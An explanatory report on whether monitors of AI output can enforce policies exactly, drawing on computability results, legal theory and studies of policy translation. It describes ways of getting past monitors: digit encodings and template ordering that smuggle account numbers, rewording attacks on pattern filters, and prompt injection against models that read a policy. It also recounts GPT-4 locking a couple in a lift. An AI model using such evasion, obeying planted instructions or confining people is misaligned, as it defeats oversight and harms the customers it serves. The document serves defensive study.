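Another reason is that the monitor may detect a violation too late. In the paper's example, a program declares that it has finished with a shared resource, and a service then gives the resource to another program. The monitor can detect the first program using the resource again, but by then both programs have access and the service can't take the resource back.

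Rewriting a program can enforce some policies that monitoring it can't. Suppose a computer holds a secret file, and a program must behave exactly as it would if the file didn't exist. A monitor can't check this because it would have to compare two runs that may stay out of step indefinitely. But a rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file, without anyone having to determine whether the original program would have reacted to it. The reply templates that the bank's own software fills in work similarly, because the model's replies can't depend on an account number it never receives.

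### When an exact monitor exists

Amer and colleagues applied this theory to monitors that judge a language model's text. They call a model full if, for every finite text, there is a prompt and a seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) with which the model produces that text. Their main theorem is that for a full model, an exact monitor exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

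If an algorithm can decide whether a given text is in the forbidden set *B*, a monitor can enforce the policy without error by running the algorithm on each reply and blocking those in *B*.

For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact monitor *F*. The following procedure then decides whether any given text *w* is in *B*:

1. List all pairs of a prompt and a seed in a fixed order, and run the model on each until it produces *w*. The search must end, because the model is full.
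2. Note the prompt *u* that produced *w*.
3. Run the monitor to get *F*(*u*, *w*). It always returns a verdict, because a monitor is by definition a program that finishes.
4. If the verdict is 1, *w* is in *B*. If it is 0, *w* is not.

The last step is correct because an exact monitor makes no mistakes on anything the model can produce, and the search has shown that the model can produce *w* from *u*. The search might take impractically long, but decidability only requires that it end. An exact monitor for an undecidable policy would therefore make the policy decidable, which is a contradiction.

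The same reasoning shows that a monitor for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many texts. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add a table correcting those verdicts, and the corrected monitor would decide the policy. Therefore, a monitor with no misses must block infinitely many permitted texts, and one with no false blocks must let through infinitely many forbidden ones.

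### From banned phrases to idealised readers

By the theorem, whether a policy can be enforced without error depends on the policy rather than the monitor. A monitor can exactly enforce lists of banned phrasings and context-free grammars because both are decidable.

No algorithm can decide a policy that forbids every false statement of arithmetic and no true one. If one could, a program could go through all the statements in order and print exactly the true ones, but Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can do this.

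A grammar doesn't avoid the problem, because Amer and colleagues prove that any generator restricted to true statements must leave out infinitely many true ones. The difficulty comes from statements that generalize over all numbers and use both addition and multiplication. With addition alone, truth is decidable. A monitor can easily check "£40 plus £25 is £65", and it can compare a stated balance with the bank's ledger.

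Next, take a policy that forbids programs that would email the customer file to a stranger. Given any computation, an attacker can write this program:

```
run the computation, without taking any other action
when it finishes, email the customer file
```

Some programs run a computation and are harmful exactly when it finishes. A monitor that could judge every such program correctly from its text would solve the halting problem. For example, if the computation searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture, the monitor would have to settle the conjecture before approving the program.

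The argument covers every policy that judges programs only by their actions, except those that permit all programs or forbid all of them. This is a version of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what programs compute. Harm is easier to confirm than safety, though, because a harmful program run in isolation will eventually try to send the email, while someone running a safe program may wait forever without being able to confirm that it is safe.

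Text can also do harm through the person or machine that reads it. Amer and colleagues consider an idealised reader who carries out any program encoded in a message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. No algorithm can decide which messages would lead this reader to a harmful action, because each message is in effect a program. They stress that the theorem is not about persuasion, since people don't follow instructions this way. An agent also doesn't become such a reader just by being vulnerable to instructions hidden in documents.

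### Waiting for the action

Monitoring the email program as it runs is much easier than approving it in advance. The monitor lets the computation continue, however long it takes, and stops the program the moment it tries to email the file. It makes no mistakes because it never has to predict whether the program will try.

Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor for actions exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite sequences of actions are forbidden. If the policy is a list of forbidden actions, the algorithm only has to check whether the sequence contains one. Hamlen and colleagues had already observed that monitors enforce such "undecidable" policies by waiting until the prohibited event is about to occur. The guarantee holds only if the operator names the harmful actions in advance and the monitor sees every action and can stop it.

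Waiting also doesn't help when the harm comes from the text that an action delivers. Suppose an agent writes a script and sends it to a partner company to run. Sending a file is an ordinary action, so the monitor has to determine whether the script is harmful before it leaves, which is the same undecidable problem. If the partner's computers have their own monitor, it can stop the harmful action when the script attempts it. This is a good reason for a bank to put its strictest controls on what agents do instead of on the code they write.

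### Forbidding a meaning in any code

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no monitor can reliably forbid programs based on what they do. It also proves a result about meaning that holds even when replies have a maximum length.

Suppose a caller tells the bank's assistant to add three to each digit, dropping any tens. The account number 4471902835 becomes 7704235168. This looks like a reference code to anyone else, but the caller can recover the account number. Glukhov and colleagues therefore assume that a policy that forbids a text because of its meaning must also forbid any encoded version the recipient can decode. They also assume that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the monitor doesn't know which codes the user knows.

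For any forbidden text *q* and permitted text *p*, some code turns *q* into *p*, such as the one that swaps those two texts and leaves all others alone. If the recipient might know this code, then *p* might be an encoding of *q*, so the policy must forbid *p* too. Since *p* could be any permitted text, a policy that forbids even one text must forbid all of them.

This doesn't contradict Amer and colleagues, who treat a policy as a fixed set of texts. Glukhov and colleagues' policy depends on what the recipient can decode, so the same digits may be forbidden for one caller and permitted for another.

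The proof is also more pessimistic than most real situations. The caller learns nothing from a code that swaps just two texts, because they would already need to know the account number to choose it. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers usually need a code they can choose without knowing the answer. They also acknowledge that models make mistakes when applying codes, although giving a model a tool for running programs reduces these mistakes. A monitor that reads the whole conversation may also see the caller explain the code. But if the explanation is a complicated program, the monitor may have to run it to learn what it does.

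Glukhov and colleagues discuss replacing rules about meaning with rules about form, which a monitor can verify. An encoded text can still satisfy rules about form unless they are very restrictive, such as a list of approved replies. Even approved replies can carry a code. If the bank's assistant can choose only among three templates (balance, card and refusal) but has access to a ten-digit account number, it can encode the number in the order in which it uses them. Twenty-one replies are enough, since 3²¹ is just over ten billion, the number of possible ten-digit strings. A caller might struggle to arrange this, but the only way to rule it out is to keep the number from the model.

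### Limited replies, restricted programs and average error

Real models limit the length of their replies, so they aren't full, and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. The limit also makes the set of forbidden replies finite, and every finite set is decidable. In principle, a monitor could look up each reply in a table.

That table would be impossibly large, because with 1,000 tokens per reply and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible replies. A compact exact monitor may still exist for a particular model and policy. But if the policy is undecidable for texts of any length, no single method can build the right monitor for every length limit. Such a method would let someone decide the policy for any text by building the monitor for that text's length and running it. Amer and colleagues also cite a result by Ball et al. that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient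 monitor may not exist even where an exact one does.

Restricting the programs that a model writes can also let a monitor judge them without error. If every program stops within a number of steps that the monitor can calculate from the program's text, as scripts without open-ended loops do, the monitor can run each one in isolation and see what it does. A rule about layout or style wouldn't help unless it also limited what the programs could compute.

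The theorem also sets no minimum on a monitor's average error. Suppose a million different replies made up 99.9 percent of what the bank's assistant wrote, and staff had labelled each one correctly. A monitor that passed the permitted ones and blocked everything else would never pass a forbidden reply, and it would wrongly block at most one reply in 1,000. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor of this kind exists for every policy and every pattern of use, however small the required error. For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can label every possible list correctly, but the bank needs labels for only one list. In practice, that list would have to be far longer than a million replies, since a chat model seldom writes the same long reply twice. The average error is also a poor guide to how the monitor would perform against an attacker who looks for replies it misjudges.

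### Why the theorem covers classifiers

The theorem applies to trained classifiers too, even though nobody writes out the rule they compute. A classifier's weights and threshold form a program that takes a text and returns a verdict in finite time, and the theorem covers every such program. Combining several classifiers, or having a language model reason before it gives a verdict, produces another program of the same kind.

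Randomness doesn't help either. Amer and colleagues prove that if the policy is undecidable and the model is full, any randomised monitor that always finishes gives the wrong verdict on some text at least half the time. If such a monitor were right more than half the time on every text, a program could try all its possible random choices and return the more common verdict. That program would be an exact monitor, which the theorem rules out.

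A classifier can still work well when its policy is undecidable, because the unavoidable errors might all be on texts that nobody will ever write. The errors that developers measure usually have other causes. Larger versions of Anthropic's classifiers, for example, wrongly blocked fewer chemistry questions, which wouldn't have happened if undecidability were the cause. Classifiers can also make errors when the policy is decidable. One trained to recognise ten digits in a row could still make mistakes, even though a nine-line program does the task perfectly.

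The theorem also applies only to a policy that classifies every text as allowed or forbidden. "Don't give dangerous advice" doesn't do this until someone specifies what counts as dangerous. A bank could do so by forbidding any reply that a particular model, run with fixed settings, classifies as dangerous. The policy would then be decidable and the model would enforce it exactly, but only because the model's classifications would be correct by definition. Exact enforcement is useful only if the policy defines what is forbidden independently of the monitor's classifications.

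### Policy languages compared

The same prose policy can contain a rule that a monitor can enforce exactly and another that none can, so the answer often depends on the rule as well as the language:

| Policy language | What it can express | Can a monitor enforce its rules exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists and patterns | Fixed strings, formats and limited context | Yes, with a finite automaton |
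| Context-free grammars | The same, plus nesting of any depth | Yes, with a parser or a sound and complete decoder |
| Formal rules over recorded actions | The order of named events and, with variables, whom they concern | Yes for safety properties, if the monitor sees every relevant event and can stop the forbidden ones; for liveness properties, only if it can delay or insert the right actions |
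| Formal rules over events labelled by a model | The order of events that a model recognises in text, such as a disclosure | Only if no labelling error changes a verdict |
| Labelled examples | Distinctions that people can recognise but may not be able to define | Only for the labelled cases, for instance with a lookup table; the examples alone don't settle any others |
| Prose | Almost any rule, including rules about truth, meaning and consequences | Yes for rules that translate fully into one of the exact forms above; no for undecidable rules if the model is full; undefined for vague rules until someone settles the unclear cases |

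## Where the written rule and the intended behaviour come apart

Even a monitor that enforces the rule exactly follows only the rule as written. The bank wrote its rule for a purpose but will not have foreseen every conversation. The table below shows six invented replies from the bank's assistant, chosen to be awkward cases. The five forms of the rule would agree on most everyday replies.

| Reply | What the bank wants | Pattern | Reply templates | Temporal rule (likely) | Labelled examples (likely) | Prose (likely) |
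|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the verified owner: "Your account number is 4471902835." | Permit | Block | Block | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| To an unverified caller: "It's four four seven one, nine oh two, eight three five." | Block | Permit | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| To an unverified caller: "Your complaint reference is 2026120417." | Permit | Block | Block | Permit | Permit | Permit |
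| To an unverified caller: "The new card for your account ending in 2835 is on its way." | Block | Permit | Permit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| To a customer's daughter, who has power of attorney: "Your mother's account number is 4471902835." | Permit | Block | Block | Block | Unclear | Block |
| To a caller who failed the identity check: "The name is right, but the date of birth is wrong." | Block | Permit | Block | Permit | Permit | Permit |

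The verdicts for the pattern and the templates are certain. The other three columns depend on a trained model, so they show what such a monitor would probably do. The temporal rule takes "verified" from the bank's identity-check tool and uses a model to label "reveal". If "reveal" covered only calls to `send_account_number`, the rule would permit all six replies, because the assistant typed the text itself each time.

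Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it forbids something its authors would have wanted to permit, and underinclusive if it permits something they would have wanted to forbid. These are faults in the rule itself, unlike false blocks and misses. The monitor applies `[0-9]{10}` correctly to all six replies and still gives the wrong verdict on each.

A better monitor wouldn't fix the last two rows. Whoever wrote "that customer" forgot that some people have legal authority over other people's accounts. The reply about the date of birth is the kind of hint that Meyer and colleagues' telephone agents gave to unverified callers. Only the templates block that reply, and only because they forbid everything the bank hasn't approved.

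### Vehicles in the park

Hart (1958) discussed this problem in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, using the example of a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the settled cases the core of a rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, nobody can deduce the verdict from the rule, so someone has to decide. For the bank, reading out all ten digits is in the core of "reveal", while saying "ending in 2835" is in the penumbra.

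Hart added that facts do not arrive "neatly labeled, creased, and folded" for a judge to read off. For the same reason, a monitor that uses formal rules needs a labeller to decide whether four digits count as a disclosure.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. He asked whether the park rule would keep out a working military truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He then imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Read literally, the law makes the passenger guilty and the man with the blanket innocent, although it was presumably aimed at people like him.

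Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks the station is the better example. Someone could argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger was asleep by any ordinary definition, so the rule's wording unavoidably conflicts with its purpose. Schauer also thinks Fuller went too far in suggesting that words have no meaning apart from a rule's purpose. The truck is a hard case only because "vehicle" already means something, and nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead.

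Legal systems differ in how firmly they hold officials to a rule's wording when it leads to a bad result. A pattern monitor always applies the wording, so it would fine the sleeping passenger.

Hart thought that judges who stick to the wording go wrong by choosing an interpretation without regard to its social consequences. He rejected the criticism, often made of these judges, that they use too much logic, because logic doesn't determine what a word covers. Researchers on fairness in machine learning describe a similar mistake, the "formalism trap", in which people treat a mathematical definition as if it captured the whole of a social idea. The bank could fall into this trap with its temporal rule. A solver can correctly prove that the reply about the date of birth complies with the formula without showing that the formula protects the bank's customers.

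### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes precise laws, called rules, from vague ones, called standards, by when someone decides what they require. The lawmaker decides what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards. "Never write ten digits in a row" is a rule, and "protect customers' account details" is a standard.

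A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, because its writers work out the answers in advance instead of leaving them to be worked out in each case. The more often a command applies, the stronger the case for a rule. Suppose a precise rule costs the bank £20,000 more to write than a vague one, but saves 0.2p on every reply because no language model has to interpret it. At 100,000 replies a day, the saving would cover the extra cost in 100 days. This leaves out the cost of wrong verdicts, which could easily be larger than either amount.

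Kaplow also separates this choice from the question of how detailed a law should be. A rule that gives the wrong result may just lack detail. The bank could add an exception for people with power of attorney, which would make its rule more complicated but no less precise. It can't write exceptions for cases nobody has thought of, whereas a standard at least lets someone consider the policy's purpose in those cases.

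The policy languages differ in who makes these decisions and when:

| Policy language | Who decides what is forbidden |
|---|---|
| Word lists and patterns | The author, in advance |
| Grammars | The author, in advance, by listing what is permitted; anything unforeseen is forbidden |
| Formal rules over recorded actions | The author, in advance, using the events that the tools' designers chose to record |
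| Formal rules over labelled events | The author decides the required order in advance; the labeller decides what counts as each event when it reads the text |
| Labelled examples | People decide the labelled cases in advance; training decides the rest |
| Prose | The author, as far as the text is precise; the model that reads it decides the rest, case by case |

The choice of policy language doesn't fully determine whether a policy is a rule or a standard. The sentence "block any reply with ten digits in a row" is prose, but it is as much a rule as the equivalent pattern. Conversely, Alamdari and colleagues' requirement to greet customers warmly before discussing business specifies a precise order, but what counts as a warm greeting is vague, so a formula for the requirement contains a standard.

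Trained classifiers fit Kaplow's distinction least well. Training fixes the boundary before the monitor sees any real reply, as with a rule, but nobody can read the boundary from the weights. The labelled examples work more like precedents, the earlier decisions that common-law courts follow in similar cases. But a classifier only returns a score, whereas a court explains why an earlier case applies, and a higher court can overrule that case.

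### Reading a policy as judges read a statute

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the conventions courts use to read unclear laws would make language models more consistent. The researchers took 56 principles from an earlier constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude and turned each into a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five open models then judged whether replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations met each requirement.

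For 20 of the 56 requirements, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This is partly because unanimity is a strict test. If five judges each made independent mistakes 10 percent of the time, they would disagree on 41 percent of cases even under a perfectly clear rule. But for two requirements, the models disagreed in more than 85 percent of conversations, compared with 94 percent if five judges had flipped coins. One of the two was to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge in an answer about spreadsheets.

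When a narrow and a broad reading of a rule gave opposite verdicts, all five models tended towards the broad one. This varied by rule, and most of them read a ban on toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. A bank that tests a model on one sentence of its policy therefore can't assume that the model will read the next sentence as broadly or as narrowly.

He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the models how to read the rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on legal practice, including one to keep to the text and another to follow the purpose, and tested them on five of the rules that had caused most disagreement. They measured disagreement as entropy:

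```
D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)
```

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of judges that return verdict *y*. *D* is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. Averaged over 5,000 conversations, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instruction. Nearly any instruction reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit.

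The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and a second model judged conversations under each wording with each of 12 instructions. The process favoured wordings under which the 12 verdicts agreed. For five rules, it reduced average disagreement from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.1.

Rewriting one of these rules changed what it required. The original told the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the revised version told it not to "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe satisfies the revised version but does nothing to discourage torture, so the rewriting may have removed the disagreement by turning a duty into a prohibition. He and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning shifted, but their discussion describes the change in the opposite direction from the wordings they list. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no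 substantial change.

The bank could use the same method to find unclear wording before its customers do. If several models give different results for "ending in 2835", the bank should specify in the policy whether four digits count. But matching results don't show that a rule is right. He et al. note that their method doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended, and several models would probably all permit the reply about the date of birth.

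### What translation loses

Most organisations already have their rules in prose, often from a regulator, and have to translate them before software can check them. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, built a system, Policy→Tests, to do this translation. A language model reads each paragraph and fills in a form for every rule it finds, recording who the rule applies to, what it requires, its conditions and its exceptions. A second model looks for faults, such as an exception that contradicts the requirement, and a repair step corrects them. A model then marks each rule as testable if an objective check could show whether someone had followed it.

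| Document | Unique rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (part) | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |

Datla and colleagues report that 58.8 percent of rules were testable overall, but their total of 427 rules includes 42 that don't come from any of the four documents listed. For the four documents alone, the figure is about 62 percent. In the last column, which is more relevant to an output monitor, only 45 of the 385 rules, or 12 percent, could be tested from a system's inputs and outputs. Many of the others concern an organisation's records and procedures. One rule from the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to document why other data would not have been enough to detect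 bias, which no monitor could check from a chatbot's replies.

The translation also loses some rules and changes others. Of the passages that people had marked as containing rules, the system produced a matching rule for 55 percent in the EU AI Act and 71 to 76 percent in the other documents. Datla and colleagues report that it sometimes dropped qualifiers, mishandled exceptions within exceptions, and confused "may", "should" and "shall". Such mistakes can turn a recommendation into a ban or a duty into an option.

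Translated rules can still be useful. Datla and colleagues added three rules from HIPAA to an assistant and tested it on 60 prompts, many of them written to provoke violations. The share of replies that broke a rule fell from 34 to 5 percent. But the model that graded the replies used the translated rules, so the drop shows better compliance with the translation and not necessarily with HIPAA itself.

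Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, translated written requirements into a policy that software can enforce. They took 714 sentences from the requirements of a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. For each sentence, a language model filled in a template stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A program that doesn't use a language model then turned the templates into a policy for the Policy Machine, access-control software from the US standards institute NIST.

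Using a grammar to keep the model's output within the template reduced unusable outputs from 4.5 percent to zero. But it barely changed how often the output exactly matched a human annotator's version, which rose from 44.1 to 44.5 percent. Annotators can write the same rule in several ways, so Habib and colleagues also checked each output against its source sentence and judged 95.7 percent faithful. Most of the 31 errors left out a permission or duty stated in the sentence, and four dropped a condition.

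Checks on a policy's form are poor at finding such errors. In earlier work, Habib and colleagues deliberately made 120 permissions too broad, for example by replacing a patient's identifier with the patient's whole record. Structural tests caught only 9.2 percent of these, because a policy that grants too much can still be well formed. Their newer check turns each rule back into an English sentence and uses a language model to judge whether it means the same as the original sentence. This check caught 90.8 percent of the overly broad permissions. On the system's own output, the full set of checks sent 75 sentences to a person for review and found 26 of the 31 errors. In three of the five missed errors, the rule had lost a condition.

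Even a correct translation of a written rule can lose the rule's conditions if the target system can't express them. The template can record that students may register until registration closes, but the Policy Machine can't check whether registration has closed. Habib and colleagues' basic version therefore grants conditional permissions at all times, so 98 of 715 permissions (13.7 percent) give more access than the text allows.

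The strict version leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for another program to check. Without that program, students couldn't register even while registration was open. Of 390 test requests, the strict version denied 23 that the basic version granted. Both versions keep conditional prohibitions but apply them at all times, so both can also deny access that the text allows.

The Policy Machine gave the expected answer to all 390 requests under both versions of the policy, even though the versions differ on 23 of them. The tests compared its answers only with the version it had loaded. Habib and colleagues recommend the strict version, which makes sense for medical records, where a wrongly granted request can expose a patient's data. The equivalent for a bank's assistant would be to withhold account numbers from everyone whenever the monitor can't tell who has passed the identity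 check.

Human annotators also drop conditions. For the sentence "patients can view their upcoming appointments", they labelled the resource as "appointment", which would include past ones. Habib and colleagues found 18 such labels among the 714 sentences.

### Whether prose closes the gap

A policy left in prose needs no translation into a formula or pattern. The bank could add two sentences to it: "The purpose is to stop strangers from gaining access to accounts. Treat anyone with legal authority over an account as its customer." A model that reads the policy would then probably permit the reply to the daughter and block the one about the date of birth. The bank could also add the exception to its temporal rule, but it cannot write a formula or pattern that makes a monitor consider the purpose in cases nobody foresaw. This is the best argument for prose, and it is close to Fuller's.

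Anthropic made a similar choice in January 2026, when it published *Claude's new constitution*. The document replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic uses it to train Claude, not to monitor Claude's replies, and it is separate from the constitutions behind Anthropic's classifiers. The reasoning also applies to monitors, because a reader who knows why a rule exists has a better chance of applying it sensibly to a new case.

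Sceptics reply that a stated purpose still leaves the reader to decide what it requires. Researchers gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. They told the model that it was operating a lift during a lockdown for a deadly virus, and that a couple wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in the lift to keep them safe. When told that time had passed, it let them out on the grounds that keeping them there would now do more harm than good. The law's purpose was clear, but applying it still required a judgement about what counted as harm, and GPT-4's judgement changed.

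Alamdari and colleagues recommend formal languages when a monitor has to interpret the policy author's intent precisely. But a precise formula can still be wrong, as the bank's formula is about people with power of attorney.

The choice of reader also matters less if the reader stays the same. Schauer describes how baseball's two major leagues once used the same rulebook but called strikes differently. Umpires within each league were consistent enough that everyone could tell who was following the rules. A policy-reading model could become predictable in the same way, and a bank could learn how it reads "reveal" and adjust the policy's wording. But the bank would have to start again whenever it replaced the model. In the PolicyGuard tests, changing the model mattered more than whether the policy was in prose or JSON.

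Courts can also correct a bad reading in ways that a monitor can't. A higher court can overrule a judge, and in the United States courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour. When a policy-reading model misjudges a reply, its decision takes effect, and nobody reviews it unless the bank has arranged for that. The bank could easily copy some legal safeguards, such as by keeping a list of decided cases for the model to follow and recording why it adopted each rule.

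Adding a purpose to a policy can also make the monitor block too much. Suppose a verified customer mentions that her son is typing for her because her eyesight is poor, and then asks for her account number. The original policy permits the reply because she has passed the identity check. A model told to stop strangers from gaining access might reasonably block it, because the person reading the screen is not the customer. Bank staff might disagree about that case too, and until they settle it, the outcome will depend on how the model interprets the policy.

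## How each kind of policy holds up against people trying to evade it

Most people who write to the bank's assistant want a balance or a new card, but an impostor who wants someone else's account number will keep changing the request until a reply gets past the monitor. The error rate the bank measures on ordinary conversations is therefore a poor guide to how well the monitor will do against the impostor.

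### What a low error rate leaves open

Amer and colleagues express this as a lower limit on expected loss. Let *α* be the probability that a given conversation is with an attacker, *σ* the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the monitor, and *λ* the least that such an output costs. If no conversation has a negative loss, then:

```
expected loss per conversation ≥ α · σ · λ
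```

Suppose the bank has 20,000 conversations a day, one in 2,000 is with an impostor, impostors succeed one time in ten, and each success costs at least £5,000. That means ten impostors a day, one of whom succeeds on average, so the expected loss is at least £5,000 a day, or 25p per conversation. Now suppose the bank improves the monitor until it misjudges one ordinary reply in a billion instead of one in a million. If impostors still succeed one time in ten, the expected loss is still at least £5,000 a day, because the calculation doesn't depend on the monitor's average error.

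Repeated attempts make this worse. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, an impostor who makes 20 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. Cutting off callers after a few blocked replies would reduce *σ* without changing the policy, and requiring more than an account number to move money would reduce *λ*.

A monitor with no misses has *σ* = 0, but an attacker's failure doesn't show that there are none. If the bank hires testers and they get nothing through, it learns only that *σ* is small for those testers. The bank also has to measure *σ* against what it wants, not just the rule as written, because an impostor who hears the number in words can do just as much damage.

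### Patterns and rewording

A pattern always matches the same texts and is often public, so anyone can work out which texts it won't match. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, June 2026) measured how much rewording weakens a pattern-based filter. The filter had eight patterns and checked incoming requests, not replies, but it worked the same way as an output monitor's word list.

On a first set of 17 test attacks, the filter looked complete. It eliminated all the successes in the two categories it was meant to cover, jailbreaks and leaks of the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). Maiorano then tried 60 attack prompts modelled on public benchmarks and had a language model write five rewordings of each. He sent all of them to a simple stand-in for a chatbot behind the filter, and to a real model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, behind the same patterns:

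| Prompts | Blocked with the filter and a stand-in | Blocked with the filter and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 60 originals | 6 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| 300 rewordings | 5 (2%) | 5 (2%) |

Much of the low block rate on the originals comes from 32 prompts in categories the filter didn't cover. For the other 28, it blocked 21 percent of the originals and 4 percent of their rewordings. A drop was almost inevitable, since the rewording model had instructions to change the wording and keep the intent. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 rewordings by hand to see whether they kept the intent.

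Maiorano never tested Gemini without the filter, so the matching columns can't show that a model's own refusals are no better than eight patterns. He concludes only that the model's safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. Even that may be too strong, because the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply contained the filter's standard refusal wording or the server returned one of two error codes. If Gemini refused in different words, the test would have counted the attack as a success.

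Maiorano also reports that rewording requests does not help them evade limits on use, such as a cap on requests per second. That is true by design, because a cap counts requests whatever their wording. But his test sent requests too slowly to reach the cap, so the cap blocked nothing before or after the rewording.

### A blocklist that allows for paraphrases

A blocklist can cover rewordings that nobody has written yet. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to plant instructions in emails that an AI assistant would read. For the second phase, the organisers added a blocklist that caught the first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. They set a separate similarity threshold for each sentence using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample to give a guarantee about errors.

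In the standard version of this method, a developer might use a paraphrasing program to generate 99 versions of a blocked sentence, measure how far each is from the original, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest distance. If the program then generates one more version, its distance is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the list has at least a 95 percent chance of catching it.

This reasoning works only if the same program produces the new version. People and other programs reword sentences differently, so the guarantee doesn't establish how often the list would catch their versions. It also doesn't limit false blocks, such as blocking an innocent email because it happens to be close to a listed sentence. We can't tell from the contest how well the blocklist worked against people, because the organisers strengthened several other defences at the same time.

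### Grammars and formal rules

Rewording a request doesn't change what a grammar permits, so security depends mainly on who wrote the grammar. A decoder enforces whatever grammar it receives. If the bank's software let the person in the conversation supply or alter the grammar, the decoder would enforce that person's policy instead of the bank's. Careless writing is a risk even without malice. In the CoDA tests, attacks succeeded only under policies that a language model had written and nobody had reviewed. The bank should therefore protect its grammar as it would any other security setting.

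Wording doesn't affect a formal rule over recorded actions either, but the rule fails if a harmful action isn't recorded, like the deletion VIGIL missed inside a script, or if a recorded event is false, such as "verified" for a caller who has stolen the customer's details. Amer and colleagues cite research on side channels, unintended routes by which information escapes from a system, as a reason to check that the monitor can observe and stop every action.

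If a language model labels the events, an attacker can also try to mislead the model. This is another reason to take the "verified" label from the bank's identity-check tool rather than from the model.

### Classifiers and models that read the policy

Nobody can read a trained classifier's boundary from its weights. This makes it harder for attackers to know what will pass, but the developers don't know either. They discover many gaps only when someone gets through. For example, paid testers found no universal jailbreak for one version of Anthropic's classifiers, but outside experts later found one.

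A good score on a fixed set of attacks can also be misleading. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions. Fewer than 5 percent of attacks had succeeded against it on earlier benchmarks, but 32 percent of the contest's attacks succeeded.

A policy-reading model has a different weakness: it may follow instructions contained in the text it judges. Amer and colleagues cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how this differs from older injection attacks, where software can enforce a boundary between instructions and data. A language model receives the policy and the text as one sequence of tokens, and only its training leads it to treat them differently.

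OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, the source of the accuracy figures given earlier, includes tests of conflicting instructions. OpenAI had trained the models to put the system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's. In each test, a user's message tried to make the model break an instruction from a higher level. The table shows how often the model kept to the higher instruction, with the base model's score first and the safeguard model's second:

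| Test | 120b: base → safeguard | 20b: base → safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system prompt secret | 83.2% → 99.3% | 88.1% → 86.7% |
| Resist an injected instruction | 78.0% → 72.8% | 63.9% → 51.2% |
| Withhold a phrase (system message) | 91.2% → 80.7% | 79.3% → 64.2% |
| Withhold a phrase (developer message) | 90.9% → 78.9% | 66.1% → 43.9% |
| Withhold a password (system message) | 96.5% → 100% | 94.7% → 93.0% |
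| Withhold a password (developer message) | 100% → 99.1% | 94.6% → 92.1% |

The safeguard models did worse than their base models in ten of the twelve comparisons, and OpenAI says it needs more research to understand why. These scores come from using the models as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, so they don't measure how often instructions in a text would change the label a model gives it. A bank that plans to rely on one of these models should measure that directly.

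A model can still be a good monitor when it reads hostile text. In the email contest, a language model prompted to flag planted instructions caught 99.4 percent of attacks, while text classifiers caught 60 to 68 percent. Attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to get past the prompted model. But looking for attacks in incoming email is a narrower task than applying a bank's policy to replies.

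### Why an efficient filter need not exist

The theorem about undecidable policies already limits how far a better monitor could avoid these weaknesses. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a different kind of limit, which concerns the filter's running time.

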